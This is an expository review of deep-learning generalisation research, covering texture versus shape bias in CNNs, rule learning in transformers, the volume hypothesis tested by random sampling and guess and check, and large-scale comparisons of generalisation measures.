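A photograph of a cat shows its outline and its fur, and either could be enough to classify it. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated the two with style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another. They made 1,280 images, such as a cat with elephant skin, and showed them to people and to convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time, and three other networks chose it between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time.

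Geirhos and colleagues then restyled each ImageNet image after a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. When trained on these images, the same architecture classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time, so the architecture alone did not determine which of the two the network relied on.

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested whether ordinary training causes the texture bias. To check whether shape is harder to learn, they trained ResNet-50 on large letters made of copies of a smaller letter. It learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. Networks are usually trained on random crops, some as small as 8% of the picture, which often cut off an object's outline. Hermann and colleagues instead used larger crops, added colour distortion,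 blur and noise, and trained for longer. Shape choices rose from 19.5% to 62.2%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. They concluded that the texture bias comes from training on ImageNet and not from the inductive biases of convolutional networks.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) next challenged the test itself in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They pointed out that the borrowed texture covers the background as well as the object, and brings colours and bits of outline with it. The human participants had answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead took ordinary photographs, weakened one cue at a time, and measured how much of its original accuracy a network kept. ResNet-50 kept 80% when they smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they shuffled the squares of a 3 × 3 grid, which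 disrupts the overall shape, but only 28% with a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up local shapes. People kept 76% with the 6 × 6 grid. A modern training recipe raised ResNet-50's figure for that grid to 62%.

Burgert and colleagues concluded that these networks depend mainly on local shape. They also found that networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture, and those trained on medical images more on colour. The comparison between cues is fair only if the alterations do equal damage, and their own checks suggest the damage was unequal. On a scale where an untouched image scores 1, smoothing left about 0.52 of the texture signal, while the finer shuffle left 0.18 of the shape signal.

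Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described every image by a fixed set of hand-designed features and calculated J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. Their damage index is

1 − J(altered images) / J(clean images)

so a blur that lowers J from 4 to 3 has an index of 0.25. They compared blurring, which weakens texture, with warping, which weakens shape, at similar values of the index. All five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under blurring, which again suggests that they depend more on texture. The correction is only as good as the index, however. It reflects what the hand-designed features can separate, which may not be what a network can still use. Jiang and colleagues also warped the images where Burgert and colleagues had shuffled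 squares, so they did not repeat the original comparison with matched damage.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often cannot recognise the textures in the 2018 images. Convolutional networks, with all ImageNet classes available as answers, named the right shape in 4% of the images and the right texture in 21%. The usual score hides such failures because it is a ratio. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. On new images with clean shapes and clean textures, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the old images. However, the new test no longer makes the cues compete, and it takes its shapes and its textures from different classes, so the two figures measure different things.

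When an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, convolutional networks with standard ImageNet training usually classify it by texture, but training with different augmentation can reverse this. The convolutional architecture therefore does not cause texture bias on its own, so a theory cannot explain the bias from the architecture alone. It is unsettled whether these networks depend more on texture or on local shape in ordinary photographs, because the answer changes with how experimenters weaken each cue.

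### Several rules that fit the same sequences

Short strings of letters are easier to control than photographs, which contain too many cues to list. Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2021) used such strings to argue that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, prefer hierarchical rules. Wilson and Frank (2023), in *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, repeated the experiment with a better test. The training set has only four strings, each nine letters long. Two consist of a single letter repeated, and the answer is that letter. In the other two, aaaabaaaa and bbbbabbbb, the answer is the odd letter in the middle.

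At least three rules fit. A hierarchical rule treats the string as nested pairs of matching letters and returns the letter at the centre. A linear rule returns the fifth letter. A counting rule returns the least frequent letter in the string.

| Input | Hierarchical | Linear | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| aaaabaaaa (training) | b | b | b |
| aabaa (test) | b | a | b |
| abaaa (test) | a | a | b |

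The 2021 test used only strings such as aabaa, with the odd letter in the middle, so a network that counted would have appeared to follow the hierarchical rule. Wilson and Frank added strings such as abaaa, where the odd letter is off-centre. Of 100 transformers that differed only in their random starting weights, 79 followed the counting rule on every test string and none followed the hierarchical rule. Of 100 convolutional networks, 84 followed the linear rule on every test string.

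Richer training data did not make the transformers hierarchical. With 40 strings of different lengths, all 100 transformers counted. When short strings were more common than long ones, as they are in the output of a recursive grammar, 95 still counted, although the same change moved convolutional networks and recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, towards the hierarchical rule. Adding brackets that marked the nesting reduced the number that counted perfectly to 18, but the transformers as a group still leaned towards counting. The architecture clearly affects which rule is learned here. The original mistake was to test only two rules, and another rule that agrees with counting on all these strings could still replace counting as the explanation.

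Experiments on English questions are closer to real language. "My unicorn does move" becomes a question when "does" moves to the front. The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, and the linear rule moves the first auxiliary. For "My unicorn that can sing does move", the hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn that can sing move?" and the linear rule gives "Can my unicorn that sing does move?"

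*Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reported that transformers follow the linear rule on this kind of task. *Coloring the Blank Slate* (2022) compared models trained from scratch with models pretrained on a large body of text. None of the models trained from scratch learned the hierarchical rule, and their errors mostly followed the linear one. The pretrained models usually generalised hierarchically, although mBART moved the correct auxiliary only 59% of the time in English questions. Pretraining changes the starting weights, so a preference that looks innate when a model is later trained on the task can come from the pretraining data.

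The training objective matters too. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) reports that transformers can acquire the hierarchical preference when they train as language models, which predict every word of a sentence. The paper's explanation is that the linear rule looks simpler if only the moved auxiliary matters, but when a model must predict every word, one hierarchical grammar may be simpler than a separate linear rule for each of the many dependencies. The paper's evidence for this is a correlation. Transformers tended to generalise hierarchically when a hierarchical grammar explained the training data better than a linear one. A simplicity theory can therefore predict either rule, depending on the task for which simplicity is measured, so its supporters need to choose the task before they see the result.

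Chance also has a large effect on which rule a network learns. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020) reports on recurrent networks that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the examples. Their accuracy on the first word of the question ranged from 17% to 90%. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained networks from 80 seeds in each configuration, varying the size of the model and the share of sentences that favour the hierarchical rule. Every question in the training data remained ambiguous. The scores were bimodal, clustering around two values. An average of 50% could then come from a population in which half the networks learned each rule and none learned a mixture. If so, three runs would all agree a quarter of the time, and a researcher who stopped there would report a consistent preference that does not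 exist. A theory of such cases has to predict the probability that a network learns each rule.

### Forced choices and ordinary data

A network's preference between conflicting cues may be a poor guide to how it handles natural data, where the cues usually agree. Suppose a network scores each class by adding 3 points if the texture matches and 2 if the shape matches. Shown a cat with elephant skin, it gives "elephant" 3 points and "cat" 2. It chooses the texture's class for every such image, so its shape bias is 0%. On an ordinary photograph of a cat, "cat" gets all 5 points. If an experimenter removes the texture, "cat" still wins with 2 points, and the network loses no accuracy. A second network that ignores shape would also have a shape bias of 0%, but it would fail completely without texture.

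Burgert and colleagues distinguish between preferring a cue when cues conflict and relying on that cue. In a related finding, Hermann and colleagues could extract more information about shape from the networks' later layers than the networks' decisions reflected.

Removing cues has the opposite weakness. If either of two cues is enough to classify an image, removing one at a time doesn't reduce accuracy, so the network appears to rely on neither. Removing cues also creates images unlike any in the training data, so any loss of accuracy may come partly from artefacts such as the edges between shuffled squares.

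The experiments on starting weights have a similar limit. Liu and colleagues showed that SGD can reach bad solutions, but they started it from specially constructed weights that nobody would use in practice. We can't tell from this how much of weight space such solutions occupy, or how often SGD would reach one from an ordinary random start.

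## Sampling networks without gradient descent

Experimenters can measure how much of weight space bad solutions occupy by sampling networks without gradient descent. They draw weights at random, discard every setting that gets a training example wrong, and test the remaining networks on new examples. If these networks generalise as well as those trained by SGD, the optimiser is not the main reason that networks generalise. If they do much worse, the optimiser contributes something that the architecture and random weights cannot.

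### From weights to functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues studied the parameter-function map, which takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network then computes, in a network small enough to sample thoroughly. The network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units, and one binary output. There are 2^7 = 128 possible inputs and so 2^128 possible functions (about 3 × 10^38), nearly all of which the network can express. The researchers sampled up to ten billion settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared.

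Some of these functions came up many times in ten billion draws. If all of them were equally likely, almost certainly none would have come up twice. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(88.7r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128. By this formula, the most common function appears about once in 89 draws, and the rarest is 39 orders of magnitude less likely. Most of that range is extrapolation, because ten billion draws can reveal only about ten orders of magnitude.

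All the frequent functions were simple, as measured by how well their lists of 128 outputs compress. The distribution of the random weights made little difference. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the network on more complex target functions, it generalised worse. A preference for simple functions therefore helps only if the true function is simple, which Valle Pérez and colleagues argue is usually the case in real problems.

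A 2025 paper by Mingard and colleagues varied the strength of the preference for simplicity. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reports that, in this work, probability again fell roughly exponentially with complexity, and that pushing networks towards "chaotic" behaviour weakened the preference and harmed generalisation. Changing the preference gives better evidence than a correlation between simplicity and frequency, although the change could also affect how well SGD works.

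### Why an easy fit implies a low error

Let p be the probability that randomly drawn weights fit all n training examples. Drawing weights until the first success takes 1/p draws on average, which means trying about 1/p functions, however many the network could express. Pakman and colleagues credit this view of random sampling to two 2024 papers, one by Berchenko and one by Buzaglo and colleagues.

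A bound on the error follows in a few steps. A function with error ε on new examples gets one example right with probability 1 − ε. It gets n independent examples right with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). Among N functions chosen before anyone saw the data, the chance that at least one with an error above ε fits all n examples is therefore at most N × e^(−εn). Setting this chance equal to δ and solving for ε gives

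ε = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / n

With N = 1/p, p = 10^−6, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is (13.8 + 3.0)/1,000, an error of about 1.7%. This is much tighter than the 9 percentage points from the general capacity bound with the same figures, because it covers only functions that make no training errors.

The number of draws varies, of course, and 1/p is only its average. But 95% of the time the search needs no more than 3/p draws, and putting N = 3/p raises the bound only to 1.8%. Valle Pérez and colleagues avoid the approximation with a PAC-Bayes theorem:

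−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/p) + ln(2n/δ)) / (n − 1)

Here ε is the average error over all functions that random sampling could return, weighted by probability. The same figures give 2.4%. Statisticians call p the marginal likelihood of the training data, so this is a marginal-likelihood bound.

The number of weights is not in the formula and matters only if it changes p. If a random network labelled 1,000 images as though by tossing a fair coin for each, p would be 2^−1000 and the bound would be about 51%, which is useless for a task with two classes. If the true function instead has a probability of 10^−6, p cannot fall below 10^−6, because all weights that compute the true function fit any correctly labelled data. With 10,000 examples, the simpler bound then falls to 0.17%.

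For realistic networks, p is far too small to measure by counting. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that exactly describes the outputs of a random network with infinitely wide layers. They used 10,000 training images and merged the ten classes of each data set into two. For a convolutional network, the true error was 2.3% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the bound was 13.4%. The error and bound were 7.1% and 17.5% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and 32.0% and 48.5% on CIFAR-10. The bounds are loose but rank the data sets correctly, and they rose as the researchers randomised more of the labels. Comparing the bound with rival generalisation measures requires much larger sets of networks.

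The theorem covers random sampling, so for trained networks it still needs the assumption that SGD samples in nearly the same way.

### Does SGD find the same functions?

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption directly. For each experiment they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different random starts, usually stopping each one as soon as it fitted all the training examples. They counted two networks as the same function if both gave the same label to every example in a fixed two-class test set. The share of networks that arrived at a function estimates the probability that SGD finds it. They compared this with the function's probability under random sampling, which they again estimated with a Gaussian process.

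The probability that SGD finds a function closely matched the function's probability under random sampling for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, on data that included images and film reviews. Among functions that fit the training data, the probability under random sampling varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude. SGD found functions from the tiny fraction with the highest probability, and these also had low error. Changing the optimiser or batch size altered the results slightly, although changing the learning rate could cancel the effect of batch size. Mingard and colleagues concluded that SGD is not the primary source of inductive bias.

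Mingard and colleagues compared functions, not weights, so their result does not show that SGD samples weights by drawing them from the starting distribution and keeping them if they fit. A commenter on the forum post *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian* wrote that training is roughly equivalent to this procedure, so good generalisation must come mostly from the starting distribution.

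There are also two reasons to be cautious about the agreement itself. Gaussian processes match neural networks exactly only at infinite width. Mingard and colleagues used fairly wide layers to reduce the error, but later critics doubt that the result carries over to practical networks. Also, with the cross-entropy loss, a standard choice for classification, the researchers calculated probabilities under random sampling only for functions that SGD had found. The comparison would therefore miss any function that random sampling favours but SGD never reaches.

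### Guess and check

Another approach is to replace SGD with a very different method and test whether the network still generalises. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2020), Huang and colleagues trained the same image classifier with eleven gradient methods and two that use no gradients. All thirteen resulting networks generalised far better than a linear model, so they attributed much of the effect to the shape of the loss. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested an extreme version of this approach called guess and check, which repeatedly draws all the weights at random until the network fits the training data.

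Chiang et al. began by showing that a network can fit the training data and still fail on test data. They added a term to the loss that rewarded mistakes on five test examples, and SGD found networks that fitted all eleven training examples and failed on those five. Ordinary SGD did not find such networks. They then compared SGD with several gradient-free methods, including guess and check, and reported comparable test accuracy when there are few training examples. They proposed the volume hypothesis as the explanation. If good solutions fill most of the space of solutions, almost any method that fits the data will find one.

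Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the agreement between SGD and guess and check to the starting weights. They fitted 2,000 copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, to 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When they drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6% and guess and check reached 82.8%. With the smaller starting weights that practitioners normally use, SGD reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of guess and check hardly changed.

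Large weights make the network's outputs large, so the loss and its gradients are close to zero as soon as every training example is on the right side of the boundary. SGD then almost stops, with some examples still very near the boundary. Guess and check is not affected, because in a network like LeNet, multiplying one layer's weights by 0.2 multiplies both output scores by 0.2, which doesn't change which score is larger.

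The second correction concerns how to compare networks of different widths. Chiang and colleagues had grouped networks by loss. Scaling up the weights of a network that fits its data lowers its loss, so they first divided each network's outputs by the product of its layers' Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights). This penalises width, because a layer that copies k numbers has a norm of √k, which is 10 for 100 units and 20 for 400, though both layers do the same thing. Peleg and Hein instead divided by an estimate of how fast the output can change as the input changes. At a given normalised loss, wider random networks generalised better with Chiang and colleagues' method and worse with Peleg and Hein's.

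Peleg and Hein therefore relied on average test accuracy, which needs no normalisation. As networks became wider, the test accuracy of SGD improved, while the test accuracy of guess and check and its chance of fitting the training data stayed almost the same. Both methods tended to do worse, or at best no better, in deeper networks. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, at least for small training sets. They also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted the training data perfectly, but further training improved the test accuracy of almost all of them.

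This is good evidence that SGD helps networks generalise, but random sampling also did much better than chance. Guessing would get 50% of the digits right, randomly sampled networks that fit 16 examples got about 83%, and networks trained with SGD got about 96%. Random sampling therefore achieved a gain over chance of roughly 33 points, compared with 46 for SGD.

The experiments are also very small, because larger training sets require too many draws to find a network that fits. A network that chose between two labels at random for each image would fit 16 examples about once in 65,536 draws, and 32 examples about once in 4.3 billion. Real random networks are more likely to fit than this, but the number of draws needed still grows exponentially with the number of examples. Peleg and Hein stopped at 32 examples for MNIST and 24 for CIFAR-10.

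### Counting networks with a random walk

Physicists have methods for estimating volumes that are too small to find by random sampling. Yang and colleagues (2026) used one from molecular dynamics, which simulates the motion of atoms. According to Pakman and colleagues, in many of the models, the most common test performance among networks with low training loss was similar to or better than that of carefully tuned SGD. In one example, the effect disappeared when the network was wide enough. The results favour the volume hypothesis overall and seem to contradict Peleg and Hein, but Yang and colleagues used much more training data.

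Pakman and colleagues tested whether the amount of data explains the difference. They used ten-class versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with 30, 300 or 600 training images, and networks in which every weight is either −1 or +1. A network with N such weights has 2^N possible settings, so volume can be measured by counting settings. Their smallest network had 75,958 weights.

They counted with the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed in 2001. Imagine a grid in which each cell holds all the networks with a certain number of correct training answers, A, and a certain number of correct test answers, Q. The aim is to estimate g(A, Q), the number of networks in each cell, up to a common factor. The algorithm works as follows:

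1. Start from some network. Set g to 1 and the count of visits to 0 in every cell, and set a factor f to about 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and find the cell of the resulting network.
3. Move to this network with probability g(old cell)/g(new cell), or with certainty if that ratio is above 1. Otherwise stay put.
4. Multiply g for the current cell by f, and add 1 to its count of visits.
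5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the visits are nearly even, for instance when the least visited cell has at least 80% of the average. Then reset the counts, replace f with its square root, and continue. Stop when f is almost exactly 1.

Suppose one cell holds 1,000 times as many networks as its neighbour. A random flip is then 1,000 times as likely to lead from the neighbour into the large cell as the other way. If the estimates of g have the correct ratio, the algorithm accepts every move out of the large cell but only one in 1,000 into it, and the walk spends equal time in both. If the estimate for the large cell is too low, the walk visits that cell too often, and step 4 raises the estimate. The corrections set by f are large and fast early on and become finer later.

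*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) had used this algorithm on a small network and a toy data set of spirals. Most of the volume with no training error had very high test accuracy, and this effect was stronger in deeper networks. Pakman and colleagues needed several shortcuts to go beyond toy data. They split the grid into overlapping regions, each with its own walker, and let neighbouring walkers swap networks. They also considered only networks with at most five training errors and with test accuracy in a ten-point-wide band around the peak. Even with these shortcuts, the slowest run took 645 hours.

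Almost all networks that fit the training data had a test accuracy close to the peak, so random sampling would achieve about that accuracy. For the smallest network, the table compares the peak with the test accuracy from gradient descent on the whole training set and from SGD.

| Data set | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
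| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

A deeper and a wider network gave similar results. The advantage over random sampling shrank between 30 and 300 images in all twelve comparisons (three networks, two data sets and two training methods). Between 300 and 600 images, it shrank in eight and grew slightly or moderately in four. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias is essential when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate, which would reconcile Peleg and Hein's findings with those of Yang and colleagues.

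The reconciliation is plausible but incomplete. With 600 images, gradient descent still beat random sampling by 5.4 to 13.5 percentage points, and the experiment doesn't show that this advantage would vanish with MNIST's full training set of 60,000 images. The gap also shrank partly because it was measured in percentage points, and accuracies have less room to differ as they approach 100%. With 30 MNIST images, the smallest network made 1.7 times as many errors under random sampling as under gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, this ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Networks with weights of −1 and +1 are also unusual, as Pakman and colleagues acknowledge.

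### A case where random sampling provably fails

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) used proofs instead of experiments, but for a much simpler model, matrix factorisation. The learner has to recover a table of numbers from a few measurements, and represents the table as a product of several weight matrices. The number of matrices is the depth, and their inner size is the width. The true table has low rank, meaning its rows are combinations of only a few basic rows. Suppose the first row is (1, 2) and the second is (2, ?). If the rank is one, the second row must be a multiple of the first, so the missing number is 4.

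Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check gets worse at this task as width grows, until it does no better than weights drawn without looking at the data. In the limit of infinite width, the entries of a product of random matrices become independent, so the 1 and the two 2s give no information about the missing entry. The proof allows nonlinear functions between the matrices if they are antisymmetric, meaning that changing the sign of the input only changes the sign of the output. Gradient descent from small starting weights provably recovers the table in a related case, with two matrices and no nonlinear function. Researchers dispute whether it does so by keeping some norm of the table small.

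Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check approaches perfect generalisation as depth grows, provided that the true matrix has rank one, the network has no nonlinear functions, and the random products are rescaled to a fixed size. Depth helps in this case because a product of many random matrices is usually close to rank one, which matches the task. In Peleg and Hein's experiments with images, greater depth made guess and check worse.

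The proof refutes the claim that the volume hypothesis holds for every architecture and task, but it is weaker evidence about image classifiers. Each column of the table corresponds to the network's output for an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and no two of these inputs share a nonzero entry. Photographs, however, can resemble one another, and even an infinitely wide random network tends to give similar photographs similar outputs. The width theorem also fixes in advance how closely the weights must fit the measurements, so it does not show whether guess and check would succeed at any given width if the fit had to be closer.

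### The volume around a trained network

None of these methods works for a language model with millions of weights. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, instead estimate the volume of the region around a single trained network in which networks behave alike. They move from the network's weights in a random direction until its outputs have changed by a set amount, record the distance, and repeat this in many directions. Volume depends on distance to the power n, where n is the number of weights, so a few long directions account for nearly all of the volume, and random sampling usually misses them. They therefore use the optimiser's records to sample more often in directions that are probably flat, meaning that the outputs change slowly along them. For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, they estimate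 that random starting weights would land in the region with a probability of one in 10^360,000,000.

They then trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with an additional incentive to fail on a held-out set of images. These "poisoned" networks fitted the training data but generalised worse, and by the end of training they occupied smaller regions than normal networks. The volume hypothesis predicts this, but the result is weak support for it, because the total volume of bad solutions also depends on the number of bad regions. If each good region were 1,000 times as large as each bad one, but there were a million times as many bad regions, random sampling would still nearly always return a bad network.

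Scherlis and Belrose endorse the basin volume hypothesis, on which training reaches each low-loss region with a probability proportional to its volume but may favour some weights within it. This is weaker than the claim that SGD samples weights exactly as guess and check does, which they do not think is true. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 4 in one direction and 1 in another. Gradient descent multiplies the initial spread of the weights by e^(−4t) in the first direction and e^(−t) in the second, so at t = 2 the spreads differ by a factor of about 400. In a Bayesian posterior with a uniform prior, they would differ by a factor of 2. The basin volume hypothesis relies on random starting weights to spread the runs fairly across regions, so it is compatible with the finding that SGD stays near bad solutions when it starts from weights that fit random labels.

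### What the volume hypothesis claims

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the claims that researchers test under one name.

| Source | Claim | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | Generalisation does not depend strongly on the optimiser | SGD clearly outperforms guess and check |
| Pakman and colleagues | Among weights with no training error, those with low test error fill a large volume | Random networks that fit the data usually generalise badly |
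| Alexander and colleagues | Good solutions are much more probable than bad ones among random weights that fit | Guess and check usually returns a bad solution |
| Scherlis and Belrose | Training reaches low-loss regions in proportion to their volume | Training favours some regions far more than their volume implies |

Peleg and Hein's result on handwritten digits contradicts the first claim, since SGD beat guess and check by more than 13 points. Typical random networks met a standard of 80% accuracy but not one of 95%, so whether the result contradicts the second and third claims depends on which standard counts as good. The last claim is about training and could be false even if nearly all the volume generalised well, because SGD might tend to find networks in an unusual part of it.

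Pakman and colleagues also object that volume is a poor basic explanation, because it is either circular or ill-defined. Saying that networks generalise because most solutions generalise nearly restates the fact. The training set and the architecture also do not determine the volume of good solutions, because whether a solution generalises depends on the new data as well as the network. Valle Pérez and colleagues had made a similar complaint about explanations based on flat minima, which do not explain why some solutions occupy so much more space than others.

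Despite the charge of circularity, the hypothesis has testable content. It predicts that guess and check will do about as well as SGD, and Peleg and Hein found a setting where this prediction fails. But it does not explain the volumes themselves. Pakman and colleagues would derive them from simplicity bias, which can be measured without test data by drawing random weights and counting how often each function appears. To explain good generalisation, this account must also assume that the true function is simple.

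## Comparisons across large sets of trained networks

Random sampling and counting are practical only for small networks or small training sets. To test theories on networks of a more ordinary size, researchers train hundreds or thousands of them with different settings and look for a generalisation measure that tracks how well they generalise. A generalisation measure is a number that researchers can compute from a trained network and its training data, without test data. Most theories suggest one. For example, if small weights explain generalisation, networks with smaller weights should have smaller generalisation gaps.

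The usual test is whether the measure ranks the networks in the same order as their generalisation gaps. This test is lenient. Many bounds on a network's error are above 100%, so they don't limit the error of any particular network, but they could still pass the test by rising and falling with the gap.

### Margin, path norm and sharpness

The margin of a training example is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. If a network scores a photograph of a cat 7 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 1 for "horse", the margin is 3. For a whole network, researchers often use the 10th percentile of the margins across the training set rather than the smallest margin, which may depend on one odd example. A large margin is supposed to go with a small generalisation gap, so the measure is one divided by the margin.

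The path norm is found by multiplying the weights along each route from an input to an output, squaring the products, adding them up and taking the square root. For example, a network with one input, two hidden units and one output has two routes. If one has weights 3 and 1 and the other has weights 2 and 2, the products are 3 and 4, so the path norm is √(9 + 16) = 5. In many networks, multiplying both first-layer weights by ten and dividing both second-layer weights by ten does not change the function. This rescaling leaves the path norm at 5 but raises the ordinary norm of the weights from about 4 to about 36.

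Sharpness here is one divided by the distance the weights can move in the worst direction before the training error exceeds 10%. This differs from the sharpness in the edge of stability, which is a curvature. A magnitude-aware version moves each weight in proportion to its size, because equal shifts mostly test the small weights. A shift of 0.1 can reverse the sign of a weight of 0.05 but hardly affects a weight of 5. PAC-Bayes measures of flatness are similar but use random shifts instead of the worst one.

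### Ranking networks

Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, compares two orderings pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose four networks have gaps of 2, 4, 6 and 8%, and a measure ranks them 1, 3, 2 and 4. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, and the networks with gaps of 4% and 6% are the wrong way round, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. A perfect ordering gives 1, a reversed ordering gives −1, and an unrelated one gives about 0.

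Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, used τ to test more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. Their main analysis used 2,187 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of seven settings with three values each: batch size, learning rate, depth, width, optimiser, weight penalty and dropout, which switches off random units during training. They repeated the experiment five times on CIFAR-10 and once on photographs of house numbers. They stopped each run when the training loss reached about 0.01, because otherwise the loss alone could have predicted the generalisation gap. The small differences in loss that remained still had a τ of 0.15 with the gap.

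A high τ can be misleading. Jiang and colleagues imagined a measure that reflects only depth and orders networks of equal depth at random. Its τ would be 0.36 in this set, because depth affects the gap. They therefore also calculated τ within small groups of networks that differed in only one setting, and averaged the results over all the groups and all seven settings. On this test the imaginary measure scores only 0.11.

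| Measure | τ over all networks | Average τ, one setting changed |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Sharpness bound | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Inverse margin | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.43 |

For comparison, ranking the networks by their true generalisation gaps plus random noise of about 2 percentage points scored 0.71 on the first test and 0.49 on the second. Magnitude-aware sharpness did slightly better than this noisy ranking on the second test.

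The worst-performing bound depends on each layer's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch its input. Networks with larger values of this bound tended to have smaller generalisation gaps. Networks that ended further from their starting weights also tended to generalise better, contrary to theories that favour solutions close to those weights.

In a third test, Jiang and colleagues tried to get closer to identifying causes. They calculated how much knowing which of two networks has the higher value of a measure helps in guessing which has the larger gap, when up to two of the settings are already known. They took the lowest result over all choices of those settings as the measure's score. On a scale from 0 to 1, magnitude-aware sharpness scored 0.054, about the same as the true gaps with noise of 5 percentage points (0.050). The number of weights scored 0. The spectral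 bound scored 0.036 because this test ignores the direction of a relationship, and most of the bound's information came from depth. With only two settings known, the other five can still affect both the measure and the gap, and Jiang and colleagues called their approach a small step towards identifying causes.

### From averages to worst cases

A measure of generalisation can have a low average error and still fail completely on one kind of change. If it correctly predicts the effect of nine changes in settings but is always wrong about one other, its average error is 10%. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argued that a theory is only as strong as its weakest part, and proposed scoring each measure by its worst case.

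They compared settings that differed in one respect, such as two-layer networks and otherwise identical three-layer ones. They trained ten networks with each setting, which gives 100 pairs, and calculated the sign error, which is the share of pairs that a measure put in the wrong order. Tossing a coin would give a sign error of 50%. They gave more weight to pairs with very different generalisation gaps and dropped comparisons that were mostly noise. An average τ of 0.52 corresponds to an average sign error of 24%, but they scored each measure by its largest sign error for any change in settings.

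None of the 24 measures did better than a coin. For each of them, Dziugaite and colleagues found at least one change for which the measure was wrong about every pair. They then looked at the changes by type:

- **Training-set size.** Most measures correctly predicted that more data reduces the gap. Some measures that multiply the norms of the layers sometimes rose instead, mainly in shallow, narrow networks. Nagarajan and Kolter had found the same problem in 2019, in work that questioned uniform convergence.
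- **Depth.** Every measure failed completely somewhere, and many failed for most changes. One PAC-Bayes measure of flatness did well when depth increased from three layers to four but failed completely from four to five. Almost all of its failures were on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly.
- **Width.** The worst sign errors were all close to 100%, but only 328 of 4,000 comparisons were usable, because width hardly changed the gap.
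- **Learning rate.** Measures derived from norms did better than the others.

The worst-case score cannot improve as experimenters add settings, so it is a harsh test of a rule of thumb. It is better suited to testing a claim that some quantity explains generalisation across all those settings. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, preferred neither score and argued that the right criterion depends on the application. Someone choosing an architecture needs a measure that responds correctly to architecture, and may not care how it responds to batch size.

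In both comparisons, the path norm and PAC-Bayes flatness did fairly well on average and spectral measures did badly. On CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues found measures that predicted the effect of depth well, but Dziugaite and colleagues found none that did much better than chance, even on average. Most of the networks in the 2019 study used dropout and none in the 2020 study did, which may partly explain the difference. The ranking of measures therefore depends on which networks the experimenters train.

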